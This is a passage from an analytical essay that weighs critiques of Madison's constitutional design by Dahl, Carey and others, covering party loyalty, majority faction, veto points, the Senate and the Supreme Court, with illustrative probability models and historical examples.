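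Madison relied on officeholders' self-interest to make them defend the rights of their office. This motive is strongest when one person holds the office. A president who gains control over military policy can use all of that control personally. A member of Congress who wins the same control back for Congress shares it with more than 500 colleagues, but she alone may suffer if the president campaigns against her. She also benefits from her colleagues' efforts even if she does nothing. The mechanism therefore gives legislators a weaker reason to defend their institution than it gives the president, although Madison feared the legislature most.

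Carey's own complaints about modern American government raise a similar difficulty. Carey says the framers expected the Constitution to be "a self-adjusting or self-correcting mechanism", in which officials with the right powers and motives would settle the boundaries between the branches. He also believes that the modern Supreme Court makes laws without being held accountable, and takes this as evidence that Americans have forgotten or discarded the framers' concern about separating powers. If he is right about the Court, Congress should have had both the means and the motive to resist. A mechanism that stops working when people lose interest in its principles depends on commitment to those principles as well as on ambition. This is close to Dahl's view that shared norms do much to restrain officials.

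### Loyalty to a party

The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes attacked the motive premise in a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article, "Separation of Parties, Not Powers". NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* described their target as an orthodoxy that "junior high school students can recite". They argued that political parties had changed what officials gain by resisting one another.

A legislator's career depends heavily on her party. Voters often judge candidates for Congress by what they think of the president, so she has a reason to protect a president from her own party and embarrass one from the other. Competition between Congress and the president can be fierce when different parties control them, but may almost disappear when one party controls both. NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned* summarises a 2007 lecture in which Pildes called competition between parties,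 rather than between branches, the central dynamic of government.

Madison's account and theirs predict different behaviour when party control changes but the Constitution does not. If legislators are defending Congress as an institution, they should resist overreach by a president of either party. If they are defending their party, they should insist on constitutional limits only when the other party holds the presidency. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) calls members of Congress who behave in the second way "situational constitutionalists" and treats their behaviour as a breakdown of the separation of powers. Republicans who resist a Democratic president out of party loyalty are still checking him, but not for the reason Madison gave.

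Nixon's fall partly fits both accounts. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and had a motive to pursue the investigations. But the leaders who told Nixon that he could not survive were Republicans, so party loyalty had limits. They may have been protecting the Constitution, or just their party from an unpopular president.

Levinson and Pildes weaken Madison's explanation of why officials resist each other, but they do not show that separate branches are useless. An opposition party that controls Congress can demand documents and block appointments because the Constitution gives Congress those powers and a separate election. Parties can supply the ambition Madison was looking for, but his design cannot guarantee that rival parties will hold different branches, since that depends on the voters.

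The restraint on a government also depends on the voting method. The legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum, in an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, extends the point about parties to all forms of government and adds that the voting method affects which party systems arise. A system that usually gives one party a majority may leave that party in control of the whole government. A proportional system often produces coalitions, whose members have reasons to watch each other. Changing the voting method could therefore affect the restraint on a government as much as adding a veto would.

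Ferejohn notes that Levinson and Pildes suggested ways to make checks more effective when one party controls the government. He too expects the Madisonian version to work poorly then. A rule that let the minority party open investigations would strengthen checks in that situation, because it would give power to people who already want to use it.

### Checks as insurance

Madison can give up much of this argument and still defend separate branches. A constitution-maker can hope that elections and conscience will restrain officials and still want another safeguard in case those fail, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Madison's phrase "auxiliary precautions" fits this defence better than Hypothesis 1 does. This defence assumes only that elections sometimes miss serious abuses and that a rival branch would catch some of them.

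Stephen Holmes gives a reason to think it would. He argues that officials dislike admitting their own mistakes but are "only too happy to identify and make known the mistakes of others". He therefore wants the power to correct mistakes to be separate from the power to make them. A legislature that did not design a failed policy has less reason to hide the failure than the executive that did. If the legislature publicises what it finds, it can also help voters do their own job better.

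How much protection a rival branch adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as elections. In an example with invented numbers, elections miss 20 per cent of 1,000 serious abuses, and a rival branch misses 30 per cent. If the failures are independent, the branch catches 140 of the 200 abuses that elections miss, and both checks miss the other 60, or 6 per cent of the total.

Now suppose that the branch fails whenever elections do. It still misses 30 per cent of abuses overall, including the entire 20 per cent that elections miss. Together, the two checks therefore miss 20 per cent, the same as elections alone. The branch would look fairly effective because it would catch 70 per cent of abuses, but elections would have stopped all of those without it.

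Party loyalty can produce this overlap. Voters who forgive a president's abuse may also elect a Congress from the president's party, which then has little reason to investigate. Suppose that the failures are independent when different parties control the two branches, that they overlap completely when one party controls both, and that half of all abuses occur under each arrangement:

| Who controls the branches | Elections alone miss | Elections and the rival branch both miss |
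|---|---|---|
| Different parties | 20% | 6% |
| The same party | 20% | 20% |
| Average over both | 20% | 13% |

A less capable check can be better insurance if it fails for different reasons. An independent court that missed half of all abuses, but whose failures were unrelated to those of elections, would leave only 10 per cent undetected by both. That is better than the 13 per cent in the table, even though the rival branch detects more abuses by itself. So the insurance reply supports having a second check, but the choice between a legislature, a court and some other body depends on why each one fails.

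But a rival branch can block good laws as well as abuses, and dividing power can make it harder for voters to know whom to blame. In the example, that confusion would raise the share of abuses that elections miss. If the two checks fail independently, elections would have to miss more than two-thirds of all abuses before the country became worse off than with elections alone, because 30 per cent of two-thirds is 20 per cent. If the branch fails whenever elections do, any increase makes the country worse off.

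## Majority faction: does a large and varied republic prevent it?

When most voters want to persecute a minority, elections reward the politicians who do it, and a legislature and president chosen by those voters may both go along. Madison's protection against this danger is the size and variety of the country. Dahl makes the control of factions his second necessary condition for a non-tyrannical republic, and he turns Madison's case for size into hypotheses that run roughly as follows:

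1. A republic cannot remove the causes of faction, so it must control the effects.
2. A majority can control a minority faction by outvoting it.
3. The larger, more spread out and more varied the electorate is, the less likely a majority faction is to exist, and the less likely it is to act as a unit if it does.

Madison thinks the causes of faction are permanent because people divide so easily. Where they lack a serious quarrel, he writes, "the most frivolous and fanciful distinctions" have been enough to set them against each other. Complete agreement is therefore hopeless, but a country may still be able to weaken a cause it cannot remove. Madison later came close to saying so. Dahl (2005), in *James Madison*, describes how Madison changed his mind on several points as he gained experience of the new government. He had called the unequal distribution of property the most common source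 of faction, but came to believe that if most citizens could own some property, majorities would no longer endanger it.

The hypothesis about minority factions also needs qualifying. To outvote a faction, the majority has to notice the harm and agree on a response. If the harmful measure is already law, the majority also has to win a repeal, which a minority may be able to block. According to Dahl, Madison eventually decided that the greatest threat in the American republic came from a minority, and that members of the majority had to organise their own party to defend their rights. In the 1790s he helped Jefferson build one. Madison had recommended a large republic partly because majorities would find it hard to organise there, so his need for a majority party was awkward.

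### Good majorities and bad ones

Dahl's main objection to the third hypothesis is that whatever obstructs bad majorities also obstructs good ones. A national majority that wants to free enslaved people has to find its supporters and organize them over the same distances as one that wants to cancel debts. If the country's size makes this difficult, it protects slaveholders as well as creditors.

Madison believed that the obstacles would mostly stop the bad majorities. In Federalist 51 he writes that a majority in the United States could seldom form on "any other principles than those of justice and the general good". Carey (1995), in *Madison's Theory of the Republic*, calls this assertion "startling" because Madison has just described factions as inevitable and unmoved by appeals to justice. Carey defends Madison against most of his critics, but here he asks, as Dahl does, why a variety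 of interests would not also prevent virtuous majorities from forming.

Only one obstacle in number 10, the distrust among people who know that their aims are dishonourable, depends on what the majority wants. This distrust might well defeat a plot to rob the treasury, but most oppressive majorities do not think their aims are dishonourable. Debtors who vote for paper money usually think they deserve relief, and people who persecute a religious minority often think they are doing God's work. Carey also doubts that shame would do much to hold back the factions Madison describes.

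### Three groups and nine

A simple model with invented numbers helps to separate what is right in Madison's argument from what is right in Dahl's objection. In the model, a republic consists of several groups of equal size, and a measure passes if most of the groups favour it. Each group has a 20 per cent chance of favouring a measure that would oppress a minority, whatever the other groups decide.

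With three groups, the measure needs the support of two. Exactly two groups favour it 9.6 per cent of the time, because there are three possible pairs, each with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2 per cent. All three favour it another 0.8 per cent of the time, so an oppressive majority forms 10.4 per cent of the time. With nine groups, the measure needs the support of five, and an oppressive majority forms 2.0 per cent of the time.

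| Chance that each group favours the measure | 3 independent groups | 9 independent groups | Groups that always agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% | 20% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% | 40% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 73.3% | 60% |

At 20 per cent, the model supports Madison. Increasing the number of groups from three to nine removes about four-fifths of the danger of majority faction, without a veto, a court or any appeal to conscience.

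However, the calculation applies equally to just and unjust measures, which is Dahl's point. If each group has a 40 per cent chance of favouring a good measure, going from three groups to nine lowers the measure's chance of passing from 35.2 to 26.7 per cent. Many reforms begin with less than even support, so a large republic would hold them back along with the abuses.

A larger number of groups also makes a popular injustice more likely. If each group has a 60 per cent chance of favouring an oppressive measure, the measure passes 64.8 per cent of the time with three groups and 73.3 per cent of the time with nine. As the number of independent groups grows, the outcome becomes more certain to match what a typical group wants. The French mathematician Condorcet published a version of this result for jurors in 1785, two years before Madison wrote number 10. The result supports Madison's argument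 only if a typical group is more likely to reject oppression than to accept it.

The groups must also decide independently. If they always agree, an oppressive measure with a 20 per cent chance of support passes 20 per cent of the time, whether the country has three groups or nine hundred. Even partial agreement raises the risk a lot. Suppose that half the time a common passion puts all the groups on the same side, which is the oppressive side in 20 per cent of those cases, and that otherwise they decide independently. Nine such groups produce an oppressive majority 11.0 per cent of the time, slightly more often than three fully independent groups. Adding more groups can never bring the figure below 10 per cent.

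A larger number of groups therefore protects the minority only to the extent that the groups are independent. This is easy to miss in Madison's comparison with religion. In Federalist 51 he says that a variety of interests protects civil rights in the same way that a variety of sects protects religious freedom. If each of many sects wants a different official church, none can impose its own. But sects that disagree about bishops and baptism may still agree to exclude outsiders. North Carolina had several Protestant denominations in 1776, and its constitution that year barred from public office anyone who denied the truth of the Protestant religion.

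Madison's example of a rage for paper money that stays within one state has the same weakness. A crop failure might hurt debtors in only one state, but a national depression hurts them everywhere. In 1896, after several years of depression, William Jennings Bryan won almost 47 per cent of the national vote for president with a promise to coin silver freely, which would have raised prices and made debts easier to repay. He lost, so the example doesn't refute Madison's claim about what is probable, but a national campaign for debt relief came within a few points of a majority.

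### Groups with nothing at stake

Carey tries to explain why diversity would stop mainly unjust majorities. He argues that in a large republic most groups have no stake in any given dispute, so they can judge it as a jury would. He calls these groups an "independent force", whose members change from one issue to the next. In a small republic, nearly everyone has to take sides. Carey bases this reading on Madison's complaint that legislators act as judges in their own cause. In *Federalist 10*, Madison says that landowners and manufacturers would decide tariff questions differently, and that probably neither would decide them "with a sole regard to justice and the public good". A group that neither farms nor manufactures might decide them more justly.

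The model can include such groups. In this example, one group gains from a proposal and votes for it, while another loses and votes against it. Each uninvolved group has a 70 per cent chance of supporting a just proposal and a 30 per cent chance of supporting an unjust one. In a republic of three groups, the single uninvolved group decides, so a just proposal has a 70 per cent chance of passing and an unjust one has a 30 per cent chance. With nine groups, a proposal needs the votes of four of the seven uninvolved groups, which raises the chance for a just proposal to 87.4 per cent and lowers it for an unjust one to 12.6 per cent.

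This answers Dahl because size now helps good majorities and hinders bad ones. But it works only if uninvolved groups can usually tell justice from injustice and make their mistakes independently. If all seven share the same prejudice and always vote alike, the figures return to 70 and 30. If they are indifferent and vote at random, just and unjust proposals are equally likely to pass.

Uninvolved groups can also trade their votes. Five of the nine groups might each want a subsidy that would leave the country as a whole worse off. If they agree to vote for all five subsidies, all five pass, and the other four groups pay. The variety of interests does not prevent this majority, because its members want different things and each can have what it wants. Carey recognises the danger and concludes that Madison's theory requires a fairly passive government. Once a government hands out many benefits,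 he argues, few groups can stay neutral without losing out. He dates this change in America to the New Deal, the programme of economic intervention that began in 1933.

Carey probably dates the problem of vote trading too late. In 1930, Congress raised tariffs on hundreds of goods after a long round of this kind of trading. Madison himself called regulating economic interests the principal task of modern legislation and gave taxes, tariffs and debts as examples. He wrote that every shilling of tax the stronger party puts on the weaker is "a shilling saved to their own pockets". If such questions commonly lead to vote trading, it was a problem for his theory from the beginning.

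Madison also expected good judgment in a large republic because voters would have more able candidates to choose from. Carey compares this to a school with 5,000 students, which should be able to field a better football team than a school with 500. But the larger school's coach might still choose the wrong players. A larger population has more able people, but that doesn't give voters a reason to prefer them, and Carey thinks representation is at best a very partial remedy for faction.

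### Burns's question

Burns asked why Madison added constitutional checks to a variety of interests, because he suggested that any majority including so many interests would have to be too broad and moderate ever to threaten even a minor interest.

Carey replies that the precautions restrain officials. He cites Federalist 48 to 50, which discuss how to keep the branches apart. Madison refuses in these essays to let popular majorities settle disputes between the branches, but Carey finds no suggestion there that the separation of powers is meant to prevent majority tyranny. In his view, Madison left majorities "as free as the most ardent populist could wish" to enact whatever social policy they liked.

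A majority of citizens that wants a new social policy has to get it through the House, the Senate and usually the president, whatever purpose those bodies were meant to serve. Madison knew that this would sometimes frustrate the public. Federalist 63, which most scholars attribute to him, defends the Senate as a protection for the people against "their own temporary errors and delusions". He wanted the Senate to help guard against both these errors and officeholders who abuse their power.

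A simpler answer to Burns's question is that a majority does not have to include everyone. Five groups out of nine can be very moderate towards one another and still ruin the other four. Madison claimed only that a variety of interests makes oppression less probable, so he could reasonably want another protection against the remaining danger.

Madison did think diversity made some precautions unnecessary. In a passage Carey quotes from Federalist 51, Madison says a large republic gives "less pretext" for creating a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler, to defend the minority. Such a ruler might side with the majority or turn on both parties. Madison therefore partly agreed with Burns, since he thought diversity could replace a hereditary ruler, though not a veto or a second chamber.

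### Was Madison already a pluralist?

Dahl wrote that the Madisonian argument exaggerates how much officials can prevent tyranny by checking other officials, and that it "underestimates the importance of inherent social checks and balances", meaning the restraints that arise from independent groups in a society. Carey calls this charge "manifestly false". Federalist No. 10 relies on the large number of interests and their distrust of one another, and it names almost no institutional barrier to a majority. Carey allows one possible exception, a brief mention of federalism.

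The text mostly supports him. Representation and the Union are both institutions, but Madison values them largely for their social effects. Political scientists who explain American politics as a contest among groups have often claimed Madison as a predecessor, and Carey could fairly say that Dahl's critique should have given Madison more credit. The handbook chapter *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory* also finds it ironic that Dahl rejected the Madisonian system. It describes Dahl's own theory as one that uses people's competitive energies to prevent anyone from imposing their will on everyone else, which would also describe number 10 quite well.

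However, Carey's reply conflicts with his own distinction between oppression by citizens and oppression by officials. If Federalist 10 is only about citizens, as Carey insists, Madison's use of social diversity there shows only that he appreciated it as a restraint on majorities, whereas Dahl's sentence is about restraining officials. When Madison addresses oppression by officials in Federalist 51, he relies on elections, and then on vetoes, divided chambers and ambition.

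Madison comes a little closer to Dahl in Federalist 46. He predicts that if the national government overreached, the states would raise the alarm, correspond with each other and organise joint resistance with popular support. This restraint on national officials would come from outside the national government and depend on public opinion, but it would work through state governments, which are themselves constitutional bodies. Newspapers, churches and trade associations have no comparable part in his defence against officials. Dahl's charge is therefore unfair to Madison's treatment of majorities, but mostly right about his treatment of rulers.

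Unlike many later pluralists, Madison also expected the contest of groups to produce just decisions. He thought a decision could be unjust even if every powerful group had agreed to it. Carey points out that there is no reason to expect a bargain between two factions to serve the common good.

### Small republics and large ones

Madison argued that greater size reduces the danger of faction. In his 2005 article, Dahl calls this a conjecture and says later experience contradicts it. His evidence includes small democracies that have remained stable, Vermont town meetings, and the conflict over slavery that led to the American Civil War.

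The small democracies are evidence against the old fear that self-government in a small country must end in turmoil. Iceland has about 400,000 people and Norway has fewer than six million, yet both have long records of free elections and secure rights. A country does not need to be large to avoid oppression by a majority. But these countries are also rich, and for much of their history they had few ethnic or religious minorities. When nearly everyone belongs to one church, the majority has little opportunity to persecute another. The sample also leaves out small democracies that collapsed. To test Madison's claim, a researcher would need to compare small and large republics with similar wealth and similar divisions.

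Town meetings come even closer to what Madison feared, because the citizens assemble in person and a majority can see its own strength. Vermont's towns have governed themselves this way for more than two centuries without becoming notorious for oppression. But they mostly decide on roads, budgets and local officers. They also must obey state and federal law, and a resident who dislikes the result can move to the next town. A town meeting that could cancel debts or establish a church, with no higher authority, would be a better test of Madison's fear.

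Slavery is much stronger evidence, because it concerns the country Madison was writing about. Between 1790 and 1860, the population of the United States grew from about 3.9 million to about 31 million, and the number of states from 13 to 33. Madison's remedy was therefore applied on a much larger scale, yet the number of enslaved people rose to almost four million. Expansion also made the conflict over slavery worse, since the country had to decide whether slaveholders could bring enslaved people into each new territory.

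The varied interests of white Americans gave enslaved people little protection. Farmers, merchants and manufacturers disagreed about tariffs and banks, but most of them either profited from slavery or were willing to tolerate it. In the model's terms, groups that were independent on many issues tended to agree on this one. Enslaved people could not vote, so no group with political power represented them.

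A defender of Madison could object that slavery was the work of a minority faction, since slaveholders were a small part of the population. This would protect Madison's claim about majorities but weaken his claim about minorities. He had said that a minority faction would be unable to carry out its violence under the forms of the Constitution, but slaveholders did so for seventy years. The rule that counted three-fifths of enslaved people when allotting House seats helped them, and Dahl notes that Madison actively supported it. The rule makes it harder to say how much of the failure was due to the republic's size, because a large republic without it might have turned against slavery sooner.

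Dahl's evidence thus shows that large size is neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to avoid oppression. This does not refute the claim that size lowers the risk, but Madison's evidence for that claim was no better. In Federalist 51 he predicted that Rhode Island, if left to itself, would suffer repeated oppression by factious majorities. He had a real case in mind, since the state had recently tried to force creditors to accept its depreciating paper money, but it was a single case that he chose himself.

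Comparisons within one country are more informative, because local and national majorities live under many of the same conditions. Some of these comparisons favour Madison. Swiss men gave women the vote in national elections in 1971, but in April 1990 the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, the least populous canton, voted again to keep women out of cantonal politics. The federal supreme court overruled them that November. In the United States, Congress banned racial segregation in public places in 1964 over the fierce opposition of white majorities in the South. Many of the voters behind that law lived in states where local power did not rest on segregation, so they could judge segregation from a distance. Voters outside the South had long had that distance, but for most of the nearly ninety years after federal troops stopped protecting the South's Reconstruction governments, the national majority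 left Black southerners to the local majorities.

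## Privileged minorities: whom do the checks protect?

The white voters who kept segregation in place were majorities in their own states but a minority in the nation, and for decades their senators could stop Congress from passing civil rights laws. Dahl's charge of privilege concerns outcomes like this one. In a sentence Carey quotes from the *Preface*, Dahl wrote that Madison sought to protect "certain minorities whose advantages of status, power, and wealth" an unrestrained majority would probably not tolerate indefinitely.

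As worded, this claim is about what Madison intended. A different claim would be that the checks protect privileged people in practice, whatever anyone intended. That could be true even if Carey is right about Madison's motives, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### What a veto point protects

Supporters of a federal bill need a majority in the House, a majority in the Senate and the president's approval, or two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes it. They may then have to defend the law in the Supreme Court. Opponents need to win at only one of these veto points, where one actor can stop a change.

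Veto points favour whoever gains from existing arrangements. Suppose a mill owner legally employs ten-year-olds and reformers want to ban the practice. If the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70 per cent chance of approving the ban, independently of one another, it passes only 34 per cent of the time. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the owner has a right to employ the children or on how much he cares. A senator who mildly dislikes the ban casts one vote against it, and so does a senator who thinks it would ruin his state.

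The same rules protect vulnerable people when existing law benefits them. In May 2017, the House voted to repeal much of the Affordable Care Act, which had extended health insurance to millions of people with low incomes. In July, the Senate rejected a narrower repeal by 51 votes to 49. So the rules' bias towards existing law favours the privileged only to the extent that the law itself does. In 1789 the law favoured them heavily, since it let some people own others and gave husbands control of most of their wives' property.

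Veto points also make it harder to repeal a bad law. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required federal officials to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Congress did not repeal it until 1864, when most slave states were not represented there.

### The Senate

Each state has two senators, whatever its population. In 1790, Virginia had nearly 13 times as many people as Delaware, and in 2020 California had more than 68 times as many as Wyoming. The 26 least populous states, with less than 18 per cent of the 50 states' population, now elect a majority of the Senate.

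In *Democracy and the Constitution, Introduction*, an excerpt from one of his later books, Dahl (2003) describes how this came about. Delegates from the small states refused to accept any constitution without equal representation in the Senate, and Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that the small states might look for a foreign ally. Madison, Hamilton and James Wilson all opposed equal representation but gave in to get a constitution. Hamilton had told the Convention that the dispute was "a contest for power, not for liberty". In *American Democracy*, a review of the same book, McGowan (2003) agrees with Dahl that there is no principled reason to sacrifice the equality of individuals to the equality of states.

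Carey gives the same history but uses it against Dahl. If Madison accepted equal representation in the Senate only with the greatest reluctance, his acceptance cannot show that he wanted to entrench a privileged minority. Carey adds that equal representation may not have entrenched one at all. Madison told the Convention that the states were divided mainly by whether they depended on slavery, and that size did not divide them in any important way. If the small states share no special interest, Carey argues, there is no reason to assume that the Senate will protect any specific minority.

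Carey's argument about motives is convincing, but the history of slavery counts against his argument about effects. For most of the period between 1820 and 1850, slave states held half the seats in the Senate, although the free states had more people and were growing faster. In 1819, the House voted to restrict slavery in Missouri, but the Senate refused. In 1846 and 1847, the House voted to ban slavery from any territory acquired from Mexico, but the Senate never passed the ban. Slaveholders could use equal representation to protect slavery, even though the small states had not demanded it for that purpose.

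The three-fifths clause gave slave states a further advantage in the House, where seats depend on population. After the 1790 census, Congress allotted one seat for every 33,000 people, counting three-fifths of those who were enslaved. Virginia received 19 seats, six more than its free residents alone would have earned. Each state's number of presidential electors depends on its seats in Congress, so the clause also affected who became president. Jefferson won the election of 1800 by 73 electoral votes to 65, and he would probably have lost without the extra electors the clause gave slave states. Since presidents nominate judges, the advantage could extend to the courts.

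The Senate's own rules later created another veto point. Senators can delay a vote by prolonging debate, known as a filibuster, and between 1917 and 1975 it took about two-thirds of the Senate to stop them. In 1922, the House passed a bill against lynching by nearly two to one, but southern senators filibustered until its supporters gave up. Another filibuster defeated an anti-lynching bill in 1938, although a Gallup poll the year before had found that about seven in ten Americans favoured such a law. In the 1940s, the House voted five times to ban poll taxes, which southern states used to keep Black and poor white citizens from voting, but none of the bills passed the Senate.

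In June 1964, the Senate voted 71 to 29 to end a filibuster that had lasted most of the spring, and then passed the Civil Rights Act. Congress did not explicitly make lynching a federal crime until 2022. The anti-lynching bills are strong evidence for the claim about the checks' effects, because the minority that blocked them was shielding people who had committed murder from federal prosecutors, not defending a right.

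However, the filibuster is a Senate rule and not part of the Constitution, and Madison had argued against rules of this kind. In Federalist 58, he objects to requiring more than a majority for decisions in Congress because a self-interested minority might use the requirement to "screen themselves from equitable sacrifices to the general weal". This is close to Dahl's charge, but Madison was writing about the threshold for a vote within a chamber and did not apply the objection to the need for two chambers to agree.

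### The Supreme Court

Defenders of judicial review, the power of courts to strike down unconstitutional laws, often say that it protects minorities from majorities. Democracy Paradox's *Robert A. Dahl* (2019), a review of the *Preface*, reports that Dahl replied that the courts had mostly been a tool of the powerful and that most civil rights cases had reduced liberties.

The year after the *Preface* appeared, Dahl examined this record in detail in *Decision-Making in a Democracy*. He found that the Supreme Court had struck down 86 separate provisions of federal law in 78 cases over 167 years. Because he had no opinion polls for most of that time, he used a "lawmaking majority" (the House and Senate majorities together with the president) as a rough substitute for a national majority.

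Dahl looked first at the 38 cases in which the Court acted within four years of a law's passage, since the coalition behind the law was then more likely to be still in power. He classified each case by whether the policy was important to that coalition and recorded what Congress did next:

| Response by Congress | Major policy | Minor policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the Court's policy | 17 | 2 |
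| Did nothing | 0 | 12 |
| Other or unclear | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 23 | 15 |

When the policy was important, Congress and the president usually got their way eventually. Dahl argues that this happened because presidents replace departing justices with people who share their views. On average, a new justice joined the Court every 22 months.

A temporary victory for the Court could still last a long time. Congress banned the products of child labour from interstate commerce in 1916, and the Court struck down the law by five votes to four in 1918. Congress then taxed employers who used child labour, but the Court struck down the tax in 1922. A constitutional amendment proposed in 1924 stalled in the states. Congress passed a new law in 1938, and the Court upheld it in 1941, by which time the child workers of 1918 were adults.

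Dahl also asked who had benefited when the Court used constitutional rights to strike down laws. He found about fifteen cases in which it had protected a relatively privileged group at the expense of a weaker one. His notes list one case that favoured slaveholders, seven that favoured white people over Black people, and seven that favoured property holders over workers and others. The slavery case was *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), in which the Court held that Congress could not ban slavery from the territories. By contrast, Dahl found fewer than ten cases that protected basic liberties under the Fourth to Seventh Amendments, which mostly concern searches and trials. He found none in which the Court had struck down a federal law for violating the First Amendment, which protects speech and religion.

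These findings support the charge of privilege less than they first appear to. If justices soon come to share the views of the governing coalition, the Court cannot protect a privileged minority for long against a majority determined to curb its privileges. Dahl himself thought the Court could not have acted much differently when the basic distribution of privilege was at stake. In 1883, for example, the justices struck down a ban on racial discrimination in hotels, trains and theatres that Congress had passed eight years earlier, but the coalition behind the ban was no longer willing to fight for it. Dahl's charge concerns advantages that a majority would not have tolerated, whereas in cases like this the Court protected advantages that the country's leaders were prepared to accept.

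Dahl's count leaves out decisions about state laws, including the school segregation decisions of 1954. He acknowledged that these might be an exception, and suggested that the Court could succeed because its decisions reflected norms that many political leaders already held. Since he wrote, the Court has also struck down federal laws under the First Amendment, first in 1965 and many times since.

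But the count also misses much of the evidence for Dahl's side. It identifies majorities by the laws they passed, so it leaves out any majority that an earlier veto point defeated. The anti-lynching bills of 1922 and 1938, for example, do not appear in it because the Senate stopped them.

### Minorities that care more

Sometimes it seems fair for a minority to win. If 60 people slightly prefer a road through a valley and the other 40 would lose their homes, simple majority rule gives the wrong result. Dahl calls this the problem of intensity. Defenders of the American system often argue that its checks help in such cases by letting a minority with a great deal at stake resist a majority that hardly cares.

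Dahl answers that the checks don't identify those minorities. Wikisum's *Dahl*, anonymous graduate students' notes on the *Preface*, reports that he concludes neither judicial review nor equal representation in the Senate solves the problem. It quotes him as writing that "no solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules".

The Senate gives every state two seats, so it helps a minority with strong feelings if its members are concentrated in small states, but not an equally passionate minority in California. It also gives the same extra representation to people in small states who barely care. The Supreme Court's decisions depend on which cases people bring and what the justices think of them.

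Requiring a larger majority does not solve the problem. Suppose that 60 people each gain one unit of well-being from a measure and the other 40 each lose three. The measure does 60 units of good and 120 of harm. Now suppose that the 60 each gain three units and the 40 each lose one, so that it does 180 units of good and 40 of harm. The vote is 60 to 40 in both cases, so the measure passes both times under simple majority rule and fails both times under a two-thirds rule. Each rule therefore gives the right result in only one case.

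A rule could try to measure intensity directly. Under quadratic voting, each voter has a budget of credits and can cast several votes on one issue, but the credits needed rise with the square of the number of votes, so one vote takes one credit, two take four and three take nine. People can therefore show that they care a lot about an issue, but doing so leaves them less influence on others. Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used a version in 2019 to choose among spending proposals. This suggests that Dahl was too pessimistic about procedural rules in general, although he was right about the Senate and judicial review.

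But it is unclear that a constitution should always give way to people with intense preferences. Southern senators felt strongly enough about segregation to filibuster for months. Black Southerners also cared intensely, but most could not vote, so a procedure that measured only the feelings of voters and their representatives would have favored the senators. Even an accurate measure of everyone's feelings would not settle whether segregation was just.

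### Should change require more than a majority?

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave a general argument for requiring more than a majority. They imagine someone choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes he will be on. He faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the harms that other people's decisions impose on him. These fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because he can veto anything that would hurt him. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise as the required number grows, especially near unanimity, when each holdout can demand large concessions.

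The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. Suppose that simple majority rule has external costs of 60 and decision costs of 10, a two-thirds rule has costs of 30 and 25, and unanimity has costs of 0 and 100. The totals are 70, 55 and 100, so the two-thirds rule is best. With other numbers, a different rule could be best. Buchanan and Tullock argue that a bare majority has no special status, and that people have reason to demand wider agreement when a decision could hurt them badly.

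Their argument works best for someone whom existing law treats well. Failure to change the law also harms someone who is enslaved or working in a mill at age ten, and such failures become more common as changing the law requires more agreement.

Anthony McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, defends simple majority rule as the better protection for minorities. Suppose five groups of equal size share 100 units of wealth, and groups A and B start with 50 each. Under simple majority rule, C, D and E can vote to divide everything equally. If four groups must agree, C, D and E need the support of A or B, and either one can demand more than its current 50. The three poor groups would then have less than 50 to share. Under unanimity, A and B can keep everything. The stricter rules therefore protect the rich minority.

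The case for stricter rules is stronger if each group starts with 20. Under simple majority rule, A, B and C can take everything from D and E and end up with about 33 each. A rule that requires four groups to agree prevents this, although any four groups could still take everything from the fifth.

McGann replies that the losers can break up the winning coalition. D and E can offer 40 to A and take 30 each, so all three do better. B and C can then make a new offer. Federman (2017), in *On Madison's Majoritarianism*, explains that public-choice theorists, who apply economics to politics, regard this endless bargaining as a defect of majority rule. McGann regards it as a protection, because a majority that treats the losers harshly may soon need their votes.

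This protection depends on the losers being able to vote and on other groups being willing to work with them. For much of the twentieth century, neither condition held for most Black Southerners. The protection also comes too late for anyone the majority has already killed, and a group that loses the right to vote cannot bargain to get it back. Buchanan and Tullock's approach is therefore more persuasive for new laws that could do irreversible harm, and McGann's for correcting harm that the law already permits, but a single threshold for all legislation cannot serve both purposes.

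Buchanan and Tullock can answer that reformers could win over people who benefit from existing arrangements by compensating them. When Congress freed the enslaved people of Washington, D.C. in 1862, it offered slaveholders loyal to the Union up to $300 for each person. The payments made emancipation easier to accept, but they compensated slaveholders for giving up people they had no right to own, and did not compensate the people they had enslaved for years of forced work.

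### Which group gains?

Carey asks critics of the separation of powers to name the people it benefits, and he finds no good answer. He writes that showing the Constitution departs from majority rule does not show that the departure was "designed to benefit a specific, identifiable interest".

The checks have benefited different groups at different times: slaveholders before the Civil War, southern segregationists for about a century after it, employers of children between 1918 and 1941, and people with subsidised health insurance in 2017. Carey is right that no single class has benefited throughout. But a rule that protects existing arrangements can apply equally to everyone and still most benefit those who already have advantages.

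Carey also argues that the checks only delay what most people want. He says Madison wanted the Senate to hold up rash measures until the "deliberate sense of the community" could prevail, and Carey expects the whole system to move eventually towards what the greater number will accept. Dahl's figures on the Court partly support this, but child labour laws were delayed long enough for a generation of children to grow up. The rules also don't distinguish a rash majority from a patient one. They held up a federal anti-lynching law even though its supporters had plenty of time to deliberate.

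Herrington (2002), a lawyer reviewing Dahl's later book in *Don't Just Do Something, Stand There*, defends the checks differently. He accuses Dahl of overlooking agency costs, the losses that occur when the people who control something do not own it. Citizens own political power, but legislators exercise it and may use it for their own purposes. Herrington therefore sees two chambers and independent courts as restraints on a majority of legislators, not on a majority of the people.

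This is a good reason to make it hard for legislators to act without public support. But legislators can also betray the public by refusing to act. If 51 senators block a bill that most voters want, the requirement that both chambers agree gives them more power to ignore the public. Dahl and Herrington worry about different failures, and a rule that reduces harmful action will usually increase harmful inaction.

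### What Madison wanted

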